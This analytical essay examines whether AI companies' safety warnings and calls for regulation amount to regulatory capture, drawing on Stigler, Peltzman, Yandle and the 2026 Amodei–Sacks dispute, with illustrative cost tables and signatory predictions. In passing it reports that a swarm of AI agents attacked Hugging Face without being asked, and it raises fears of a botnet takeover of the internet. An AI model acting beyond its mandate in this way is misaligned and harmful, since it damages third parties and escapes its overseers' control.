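# Regulatory capture as an explanation for AI safety warnings: what it predicts about who signs them, and how it fares against the evidence

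## What the capture explanation claims

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence produces policy that serves the industry at the public's expense. The idea comes from economics, chiefly the work of George Stigler and Bruce Yandle. Since 2023, critics of AI safety advocacy have applied it to the heads of the leading AI companies, who warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe and ask governments for rules. The critics argue that the warnings are meant to secure these rules, and that the rules would keep competitors out.

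The companies they accuse are frontier companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. The competitors are start-ups and the makers of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), whereas Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access. The dispute also involves company staff, because many of them have signed open letters, which are public statements that people sign individually. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed one to ask for the option to "buy time" if AI development outpaced human control. The blogger thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

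### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in favour of slowing AI development. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

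Amodei proposed three steps, which did not include a halt to training. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic adopted this step on its own and called on governments to require it of the others. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would prevent this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

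Two other passages of the essay drew most of the criticism, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes both. Amodei called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it would bind unwilling companies, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

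Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed him the same day. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to be President Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, did not. In a reply on 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints, he told Amodei and Altman to go ahead. He wrote that their two companies were the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. He told them to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", or an approval process that would override product liability, the duty to pay for the harm a product does. If they refused to slow down without their preferred rules, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

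Sacks added that caution was good business anyway, since a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge claims and customers already avoid unpredictable models. This is slightly at odds with his main charge. If caution is good business, the companies need no hidden motive to slow down, and all that remains to explain is why they also want a law.

Amodei answers that question by pointing to competition. A voluntary slowdown leaves out any company that declines to join, and companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. Within about a week, Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the main US antitrust statute. The suit alleges an agreement to slow AI and cites the companies' own public statements. The law firm Holland & Knight also warned, in *AI Pacing Agreements*,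 that pacing agreements could look like deals between competitors to restrict output. But a company that slows down entirely by itself has no antitrust problem, which was Sacks's larger point. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies also questioned the waiver, asking whether it would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

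On 14 September, Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about frontier companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, he named no company and did not explain what he thought they hoped to gain, so his suspicion about their motives is hard to test.

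The argument continued at the end of November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. A Hot Air columnist, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), saw this as a plan to put friends of Anthropic in charge of the industry. By contrast, the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found even Anthropic's best safety practice "woefully inadequate" and wanted more restraint.

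### How the accusation developed

The charge is about as old as the public warnings. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which applied Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The phrase describes a coalition of people who want a rule for moral reasons and people who profit from it. Andreessen's Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competition. That October the computer scientist Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. The same month Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory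 capture.

These accusers had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and Meta was giving its models away at the time. That does not make them wrong, but the argument for discounting a warning because the speaker might profit from it also applies to people who dismiss warnings.

By 2025 people in the White House were making the charge. That February, Vance suggested at a summit in Paris that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In May Sacks said on the *All-In* podcast that Amodei had a habit of inflating real concerns into headlines, and that "there is an agenda here". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes the passage at length, and it is milder than its reputation. Sacks called loss of control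 over superintelligent AI and widespread job loss legitimate worries, but complained that there was no evidence for the level of alarm.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). On 14 October 2025, Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

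The dispute seems to stem from California's Senate Bill 53, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*. The law imposes transparency duties on AI developers and protects whistleblowers, and Anthropic was the only major AI company that had publicly supported it. Amodei answered Sacks with a statement that stressed the company's work with the administration and, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), its wish for a single national standard.

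### Advertising and distraction

Critics often conflate capture with two other explanations that also trace the warnings to self-interest. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes all three in order to reject them all.

According to the advertising explanation, warnings attract customers and investors because a model that could endanger humanity must also be good enough for office work. This suspicion grew because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei's first essay appeared. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the interpretations then circulating. According to the distraction explanation, talk of extinction leaves less room for discussing harms that AI already does. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this complaint in the Los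 Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, pointing out that military AI systems are already helping to kill people. In TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, an engineer at the security company Surfshark combined both explanations, calling the warnings a "marketing move" that draws attention away from scams and intimidation.

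Under the capture explanation, a company profits from safety warnings through a rule, so it has to lobby for a specific measure and get it. Warnings that serve as advertising work as soon as people believe them, whether or not a law passes, and warnings that serve as a distraction work best if legislators do nothabout the harms people have stopped discussing. Capture is easily confused with advertising. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told the Los Angeles Times that the AI companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason, but the moat he described consists of investors and chip suppliers who prefer the firms that look safest, and it doesn't depend on any law.

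### Four versions of the charge

Even with those two explanations set aside, "regulatory capture" covers four different claims.

The first, the motive version, is that company leaders issue warnings because they want rules that favour their firms. Sacks's phrase of October 2025 fits this version because a "strategy" implies intent.

The employee version is that staff sign warnings because their own pay and shares would benefit from such rules. Critics seldom spell this out because they mostly target chief executives. The closest example is an aside by the Hot Air columnist, who wrote that Anthropic's flotation was "making everyone involved billions of dollars" and gave that as a reason to distrust its proposals, but did not discuss who signs letters. Capture can explain 1,224 employee signatures only with something like this version, because a chief executive's motives cannot explain what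 an engineer does voluntarily.

On the coalition version the people who give the warnings may be perfectly sincere, and somebody who stands to profit funds them, amplifies them or makes use of them. Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, put it in one line for Townhall: "The people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated." (Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote the column and that he made only a few edits.)

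The effect version holds that the proposed rules would favour large firms, whatever anyone's motives. David Karpf takes this view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei means what he writes, but still calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 2026) described a narrower case of the same effect, in which closed-model companies stand to gain if governments scrutinise open-weight models more closely.

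Few critics keep to one version of the explanation. The essay in The American Conservative begins by granting that Amodei may have benevolent intentions and asks only who would benefit. It later asks whether open-source models are "the real target" of the rules and explains why loss-making companies would want a cartel, which is a theory of motive. It ends with bootleggers and Baptists, which is the coalition version. A Heritage Foundation essay, *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, makes a similar shift within one sentence, which says that Anthropic and the AI safety community "may be getting exactly what they want" in rules that entrench one or two leaders. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, uses Yandle's pair but says that here the preacher and the bootlegger are the same person,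 which leaves a motive but no coalition.

Erickson argues in the opposite direction. He starts with donors, then claims that start-ups would fail a federal approval process, and ends by calling regulation "the cheapest advantage available" to firms that have never made an annual profit. Each step may be true, but none follows from the one before.

### Critics on the right and on the left

People on both sides of American politics make the charge, though with somewhat different fears. Sacks fears a working regulator. In August 2026 he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that models would queue for approval while China pressed ahead. Another column, Townhall's *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026), goes further, arguing that open-source development could not survive any rule that requires a central gatekeeper.

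Karpf worries about an ineffective regulator. He objects that Amodei would let the industry design its own supervision, and he doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent when the people beside them earn several times as much. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron. He wants government enforcement and cites Lina Khan, who has argued that the Federal Trade Commission could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

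A single law could have both faults if it cost newcomers a great deal and required little of the firms that helped write it. But the two complaints need different evidence, because Sacks's depends on what compliance would cost a small firm and Karpf's depends on whether an evaluator could ever say no to a large one. The two camps are closer on liability. Sacks wants product liability left in place, Erickson complains that Amodei's essay never mentions it, and Khan wants more of it.

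### Why the versions need separate evidence

If a private diary proved that Amodei believed every word of his essay, it would refute the motive version, at least for him. The effect version would survive, because a rule that keeps start-ups out does so whatever its author felt. The coalition version would also survive, because it assumes that the advocates are sincere. Proof that engineers signed a letter against their own financial interest would refute the employee version, but it would leave open what their employer hoped to do with the letter.

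Evidence about the effects of rules also bears somewhat on the motive version, because that version says company leaders expect to gain from them. *David Sacks Says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei Wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an August 2026 post in which Amodei responded to remarks by the investor Gavin Baker on the *All-In* podcast. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget. If that is accurate, it is direct evidence against the effect version and weaker evidence against the motive version, since leaders who hope to gain from a rule can misjudge what it will do. It doesn't rule out even the effect version, though, because an exemption for small firms stops protecting a start-up once it grows large enough to be a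 serious rival.

Finally, a rule can favour large firms without being capture. Kahn gives the example of food-safety rules, which big restaurant chains probably find easier to meet than a family sandwich shop does, but which still leave the public better off. Capture requires that the public lose and that the industry's influence produced the result. A company that wanted such a rule and failed to get one has only attempted capture. The federal legislation in Amodei's second essay is, by his own description, an early outline, so critics who call it capture are accusing him of bad intentions and predicting the effects of a law that nobody has yet drafted.

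## How regulation can profit the firms it binds

Obeying rules costs money, so critics who say that AI companies want rules have to explain how the companies would profit from them. Economists worked out an explanation between 1971 and 1983, mostly by studying airlines, trucks, railways and oil. Before then, most of them assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. If a rule raised prices, they saw the increase as either a mistake or the cost of some worthy goal, such as national defence.

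George Stigler rejected this view in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit. People have associated the phrase "regulatory capture" with him ever since, though he never used it in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

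### What an industry can get from the state

Stigler listed four things that an industry might want from a government: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers want to suppress margarine), and help with fixing prices. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, and he used oil to explain why. American limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery that opened to collect it.

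Air travel is the textbook case of control over entry. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938, and airlines then needed the board's certificate to fly between states and its approval to change a fare. When Stigler wrote in 1971, the board had not let in any new trunk airlines, which flew the main long-distance routes. Domestic airlines had also collected $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies by 1968, sometimes without carrying any mail.

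Passengers paid for this protection. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the board's reach, charged much less on routes of similar length. But much of the protected airlines' extra profit went on half-empty planes, because they could not undercut each other and competed instead by adding flights and serving better meals. Most of them still opposed the 1978 law that phased out the controls, but Congress passed it, which Stigler's theory does not easily explain.

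Licensing also restricted entry into trucking for a while. Between 1944 and 1959 truckers filed about 43,000 new applications for interstate licences, and freight traffic grew enormously, yet the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 to 15,923. A licence to train large AI models could have a similar effect if the licensing body turned most newcomers away.

Small firms can also profit from regulation. Under the oil import scheme, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler argued that this was because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. His theory therefore implies that regulation favours firms already in the industry, including an AI start-up with customers and an ally in Congress. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI tend to assume that regulation favours the biggest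 firms.

### Why the public does not stop it

Consumers far outnumber oil refiners and could in principle vote the quotas away, but Stigler argued that it isn't worth the effort. The quotas' annual cost of $5 billion came to about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, and few people will study oil policy to save $25. Voters also choose a representative every few years on every issue at once, whereas an industry can concentrate on one measure and offer a political party both votes and money. ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication on competition and politics, traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

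In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson applies Olson's argument to technology and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. But the argument works best when the people who lose from a rule are scattered and inattentive. Stigler found that vets obtained licensing later in states with a lot of livestock, where farmers had a reason to resist it. The losers from a barrier to entry in AI would include venture capital firms, which are rich and well organised. One of them, Andreessen Horowitz, announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy", an example raised in the interviews for Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Incumbents that wanted such a barrier would therefore face much stronger opposition than the oil refiners did.

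Stigler's own statistical results are mixed. He tried to predict the year in which each American state began to license an occupation from the occupation's size and its concentration in large cities. More than half of his coefficients were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". A largely favorable ProMarket essay on his article lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and gives the sentence about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

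Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, proposed a more modest theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a politician sets a product's price to maximize support. A higher price loses support among consumers, who vote, but higher industry profit gains support from producers, who reward politicians who help them. The politician therefore raises the price until another cent would lose as much support as it gains. At the price a monopolist would choose, another cent adds no profit but still annoys consumers, so the politician stops at a lower price, which gives the industry some of the profit it wants and spares the public the full monopoly price.

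This makes capture harder to diagnose. If politicians always divide the benefits, nearly every regulation will contain something the industry likes, even those it fought. If an AI bill contained a clause that suited Anthropic, that would be weak evidence that Anthropic obtained the bill.

### Rules that cost rivals more

Stigler's airlines profited because the board kept newcomers out. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can also profit from something that raises its own costs, as long as it raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a new rule adds two cents per unit to a large firm's costs and five cents per unit to its small rivals' costs. The rivals raise their prices or produce less, and the market price rises by three cents. The large firm now earns one cent more on every unit it sells. In general, the firm gains if the price it can charge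 for its current output rises by more than its average cost.

This can work without bankrupting any rival. The firm also doesn't have to lose money for years in the hope of earning it back, as it would if it tried to drive rivals out with low prices. Salop and Scheffman's example was an industry-wide wage agreement. A firm that relies on machines can welcome higher wages if its competitors rely on labour.

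Stigler had already described a similar case involving two industries. In the early 1930s, railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every American state limited how much a truck could weigh. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but just 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared 48 states and found that limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long (so that trucks competed less) and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Since states with good roads allowed heavier trucks, some of the limits evidently protected the roads, which benefits the public.

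AI regulation would probably burden developers of open-weight models more than their competitors. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do after they download it. A duty to monitor misuse would be a moderate expense for the company running its own servers, but the open-weight developer might find it impossible to meet.

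Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win public support in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the legal shops were closed. The two groups never had to meet. A politician could vote for the ban, repeat the Baptists' moral argument in public and still please the bootleggers. Yandle thought regulation with both kinds of supporter was especially likely to last.

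The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the coalition version of this argument to AI. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, but claims that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for favourable laws itself. That claim goes too far, because the Sunday ban suited bootleggers by closing the legal shops while putting no new limits on people who were already breaking the law. A law that sincere safety advocates wrote would bind the frontier companies first, and those companies would gain only if it hurt their rivals enough to outweigh the burden on them.

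### When an incumbent comes out ahead

The condition for an incumbent to gain from a rule is:

**profit protected from rivals > its own compliance cost + revenue lost to delay**

The airlines could ignore the last item, but an AI company earns much of its money by releasing better models, so a rule that delays a release can cost it a lot. The loss is the revenue from the customers it would have gained, minus what it saves by not serving them. The figures in the following example are invented.

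Suppose a rule requires every AI developer to pay for a safety audit costing $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a large firm with revenue of $20 billion, and 40% for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. If the start-up was making a profit of $15 million, it now loses $5 million and closes. If ten such start-ups close, and each would have taken $8 million of yearly profit from the large firm, the rule protects $80 million of the firm's profit. After paying for its own audit, the firm gains $60 million a year.

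This result depends on three assumptions. If only two start-ups close, the protected profit is $16 million and the large firm loses money. If four large firms share the $80 million equally, each receives $20 million, which just covers its audit and leaves nothing to pay for lobbying. If the rule exempts small firms, no start-up closes and the large firm is $20 million worse off, so the small-firm exemptions that Amodei points to would matter a great deal.

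A different rule might leave start-ups alone but delay every new frontier model for three months while outside experts test it. If the large firm's next model would have brought in an extra $200 million a month after running costs, the delay costs the firm $600 million, and the testing costs another $20 million. To break even, the firm would need the rule to shut down 78 start-ups like those in the audit example, but the rule removes no competitors. The firm may even lose customers to smaller firms that use the three months to catch up.

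A delay can still profit the large firm if it also delays a close rival. Suppose another frontier company is about to release a model that would take $300 million a month from the large firm. A three-month delay then protects $900 million, and the large firm makes a net gain of $280 million at the rival's expense.

| Rule (illustrative figures, $ million a year) | Profit protected | Compliance cost | Lost to delay | Result for the large firm |
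|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed audit for every developer | 80 | 20 | 0 | +60 |
| Fixed audit, small firms exempt | 0 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Three-month delay for frontier models | 0 | 20 | 600 | −620 |
| The same delay, when it also holds up a close rival | 900 | 20 | 600 | +280 |

The two rules have different effects because a fixed cost weighs most on firms with little revenue, while a delay weighs most on firms whose next release is worth the most. An audit with a fixed cost could favour large firms even if nobody intended it, as the effect version holds, and it would give their leaders a reason to ask for it, as the motive version holds. A rule that slows only the frontier would normally do neither. A company leader who wanted such a rule for profit would have to be counting on it to hurt another frontier company, which would then have a strong reason to object.

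The frontier companies each spend heavily on training because the others do, so a rule that slowed them all could benefit them all. If such a rule let the large firm put off $800 million of training costs without falling behind, the saving would more than cover its $620 million loss. The rule would work like a cartel, and it resembles the help with price-fixing on Stigler's list. The companies gain only if the rule binds everyone who could take their customers, including foreign developers and the makers of open-weight models.

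A company that already does what a rule requires is more likely to profit from it. One of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law to avoid new compliance spending and force competitors "to be operating at that level". If the large firm in the example already paid for a yearly audit, the law would cost it nothing extra, and its gain would rise from $60 million to $80 million. On this reasoning, a company that voluntarily adopts a safety measure before asking governments to require it of others is showing good faith and also reducing what the law would cost it.

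A positive number in the table's last column would support the effect version but would not prove capture, because the public may also gain, as it does from food-safety rules. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Peltzman later gave two similar examples. Large drug companies can afford proof that a medicine is safe and effective more easily than small innovators can, and many small banks disappeared under the rules Congress introduced in 2010 to make banking safer.

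### Capture through weak rules or none

An industry can use its influence to weaken or prevent rules, as well as to make them too strict for newcomers, and the academic literature counts both as capture. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms.

Their list of mechanisms has 15 entries in five groups.

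| Kind of influence | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings; procedural obstruction, such as stalling a committee |
| Incentives | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the revolving door, in which people move between industry and government |
| Information | Agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss; information management, or withholding and selecting facts; information overload |
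| Culture | Group identity, relationship networks and status, which make officials readier to believe people like themselves, people they know and people they look up to |
| Intermediaries | Influence on academics, on private regulators such as auditors, on the media, and on the public through public relations |

Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, to find out which of these mechanisms matter in American AI policy. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and other civil society organisations, mostly in the United States. The team approached nobody who was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei asked what the goals of regulation should be, which companies were trying to influence it and what those companies wanted. Wei then showed the interviewees a table of mechanisms and asked which were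 most relevant. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence on academics in 10 and information management in 9.

A chief executive who warns of catastrophe and proposes a law is setting an agenda. But when these experts talked about agenda-setting, they mostly described arguments against regulation, such as the claims that it would let China win or that safety comes at the expense of innovation. Most of them feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three mentioned AI policy being used to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet built successful businesses from their products and so had nothing to protect. The other, an economist, said that the idea of a regulatory barrier to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

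The first reason is out of date now that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. The second is still a good argument for a newcomer training a frontier model from scratch, because a $20 million audit adds little to the cost of a billion-dollar training run. It is weaker for start-ups that adapt an existing open-weight model, which costs far less. The evidence is also limited to 17 interviews with experts who were not chosen at random. These can show what informed outsiders worried about in early 2024, but they cannot measure what companies did. Most of the experts did not believe that the industry had captured American AI policy at that point, and the paper warns against concluding that it had.

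A larger collection of cases supports the same conclusion. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, reviewed 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 cases that matched its patterns of corporate capture, most commonly arguments against regulation and attempts to get around the law. Because the cases come from published articles, the counts may reflect journalists' interests as much as companies' habits.

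Warnings of catastrophe make strict regulation more likely, so they are an odd way for companies to seek weak regulation. This counts against the motive version as critics usually state it. But a company might expect regulation anyway and try to get the mildest kind. The R Street Institute says AI firms have reason to seek influence partly because they fear more expensive rules if they stay out of the process. In the worked example, a firm that expected a law costing it $100 million a year would support the audit with exemptions, which costs it $20 million. So a company can back a rule that lowers its profits entirely out of self-interest. Testing for this requires knowing which alternative the company feared. The obvious case is a national law that overrides stricter state laws, and Wei and colleagues include weak federal policies that displace state ones among their examples of captured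 outcomes.

Companies can also try to shift regulatory duties onto others. One European interviewee mentioned attempts to move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose system and specialist firms adapt it. A weak standard imposed only on the specialists can make the final product less safe than it would be without regulation. Safety and performance can both improve if suitable standards bind the developer as well as the specialists, because each side can then rely on the other to do its part. In that case a company could sincerely want regulation, profit from it and leave the public better off.

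### Why AI may be especially exposed

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI is more susceptible to capture than most industries. The R Street Institute gives two reasons why it would be. Public alarm about a new technology makes legislators want to act quickly, and AI models are so complex that legislators have to rely on the companies' own experts when they write the rules. A company can then influence a definition or threshold that few outsiders understand.

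Reliance on company experts is the more convincing of the two because it applies whether the industry wants strict rules or weak ones, while public alarm applies only to strict rules and can hurt the companies as easily as help them. The R Street Institute also argues that fierce competition gives established AI firms a motive to seek protection. It cites research in which the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind. But that many rivals with different business models would also find it hard to agree on what to ask for, and Stigler expected concentrated industries to lobby best.

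One remedy Metcalf reviews is a regulatory market, which *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposed. The government would set the required level of safety and license private regulators to achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete for their business. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) still recommends the idea, along with public registers of frontier models and of AI agents.

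*Both eyes open* (2023) argues that such a market would be harder to capture than a single public agency, because a company would have to win over many regulators with overlapping duties. It concedes that the argument is informal and that its mathematical model leaves capture out. A serious objection is that a regulator that depends on AI companies for income has a reason to go easy on them, and influence on private regulators is already one of the 15 mechanisms.

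Wei and colleagues would rather reduce the government's dependence on the industry. They recommend more technical staff for public agencies, funding from outside AI companies for academics and auditors, and stricter checks on officials who leave for industry jobs. The R Street Institute prefers to leave most of the work to private bodies and offers credit-rating agencies as a model. That is an unfortunate choice, because before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave their highest grade to many mortgage securities that later failed, and the banks that issued the securities were paying for the ratings.

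## What the explanation predicts about who signs

Three of the four versions of the capture explanation imply something about who signs an open letter. The exception is the effect version, which concerns what a rule does once it exists. If people sign because they would profit from a rule, most signatories should be people who would profit. If they sign because they are worried, the signatories should also include people who would gain nothing and a few who would lose money.

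To get definite predictions, suppose a letter asks for a rule that would help the leading companies at the expense of smaller ones, such as a required audit with a fixed cost. Suppose also that, under each explanation, people sign only for the reason it gives. Nobody's reasons are that simple, but the simplification shows where the explanations disagree.

### Seven groups of possible signatories

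The motive version predicts that executives of leading companies will sign, because the rule would raise their firms' profits. The employee version predicts the same, because executives own shares too. But an executive who sincerely feared AI would also have a reason to sign, so these signatures fit every explanation. This weakens the public argument, which is mostly about executives.

Under the motive version, an engineer at the same company has no reason to sign unless a manager asks. The employee version predicts that many engineers will sign, and so does sincere belief at any company that has hired people worried about AI.

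Start-up founders and the staff of trailing or open-weight companies would lose money under the rule, and academics without a stake would gain nothing. Self-interest therefore predicts few signatures from any of them, while sincere belief predicts some. According to the employee version, former employees have the same reason to sign as before if they kept their shares, and no reason if they gave them up.

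The explanation predicts that investors will sign warnings if they own part of a leading AI company and refuse if they back its smaller rivals. Marc Andreessen's opposition to AI rules fits this prediction, since his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME. But someone who sincerely thought AI was safe would also be happy to invest in it, so his investments and his opposition to rules could both come from that belief.

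Under the coalition version, the signers are sincere, and people who stand to profit can fund the campaign without signing.

In the table, bold marks a prediction that differs from the one sincere belief makes.

| Group | Motive version | Employee version | Coalition version | Sincere belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives of leading companies | Sign | Sign | Some sign | Some sign |
| Staff of leading companies | **Few sign, unless managers ask** | Many sign | Many sign where the company hired worried people | Many sign where the company hired worried people |
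| Staff of trailing or open-weight companies | **Few sign** | **Few sign** | Some sign | Some sign |
| Start-up founders | **Refuse** | **Refuse** | Some sign | Some sign |
| Academics without a stake | **Few sign** | **Few sign** | Many sign | Many sign |
| Former employees | **Few sign** | **Only those who kept shares sign** | Some sign, with or without shares | Some sign, with or without shares |
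| Investors | **Sign only if they back leading companies** | **Sign only if they back leading companies** | Some sign, others only give money | Some sign, whatever they own |

Only the bold cells can help distinguish an explanation from sincere belief. The executives' row and the coalition column have no bold cells.

Some predictions change if the letter asks for a slowdown at the frontier instead of an audit, since a slowdown would usually favour the trailing companies over the leaders. Self-interest would then predict that the trailing companies' staff would sign and the leaders' staff would refuse.

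Self-interest can also predict the opposite of what the critics say. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) used it to explain why so many AI researchers and executives dismissed the danger, arguing that people in an industry rarely support limits on their own gains. Critics in 2026 used the same motive to explain alarm. Both explanations could be right, since some rules help a company and others hurt it. But a critic has to say which rule the company wants before looking at who signed, because otherwise the explanation would fit any list of signers.

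### How far a list should change a reader's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 favours neither. Multiplying the odds held before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Take a reader who thinks it 50% likely that people signed a letter out of sincere belief and 50% likely that they signed for profit. Her odds are 1 to 1. She then learns that most of the signatories are academics without a stake. Suppose that such a list had a 60% chance of appearing if the signatories were sincere. If they were after profit it had only a 15% chance, which is above zero because a self-interested campaign might still find some professors to make it look respectable. (These probabilities,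 like all those below, are invented for illustration.) The calculation is:

**60% ÷ 15% = 4, so odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, or 80% for sincere belief**

This result assumes that the academics have no stake, which some critics dispute. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and he included people at universities. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, warned more generally that universities depend increasingly on government and corporate money. A reader who shares these doubts might raise the 15% to 40%. The ratio would then be 1.5, and she would end up at 60%.

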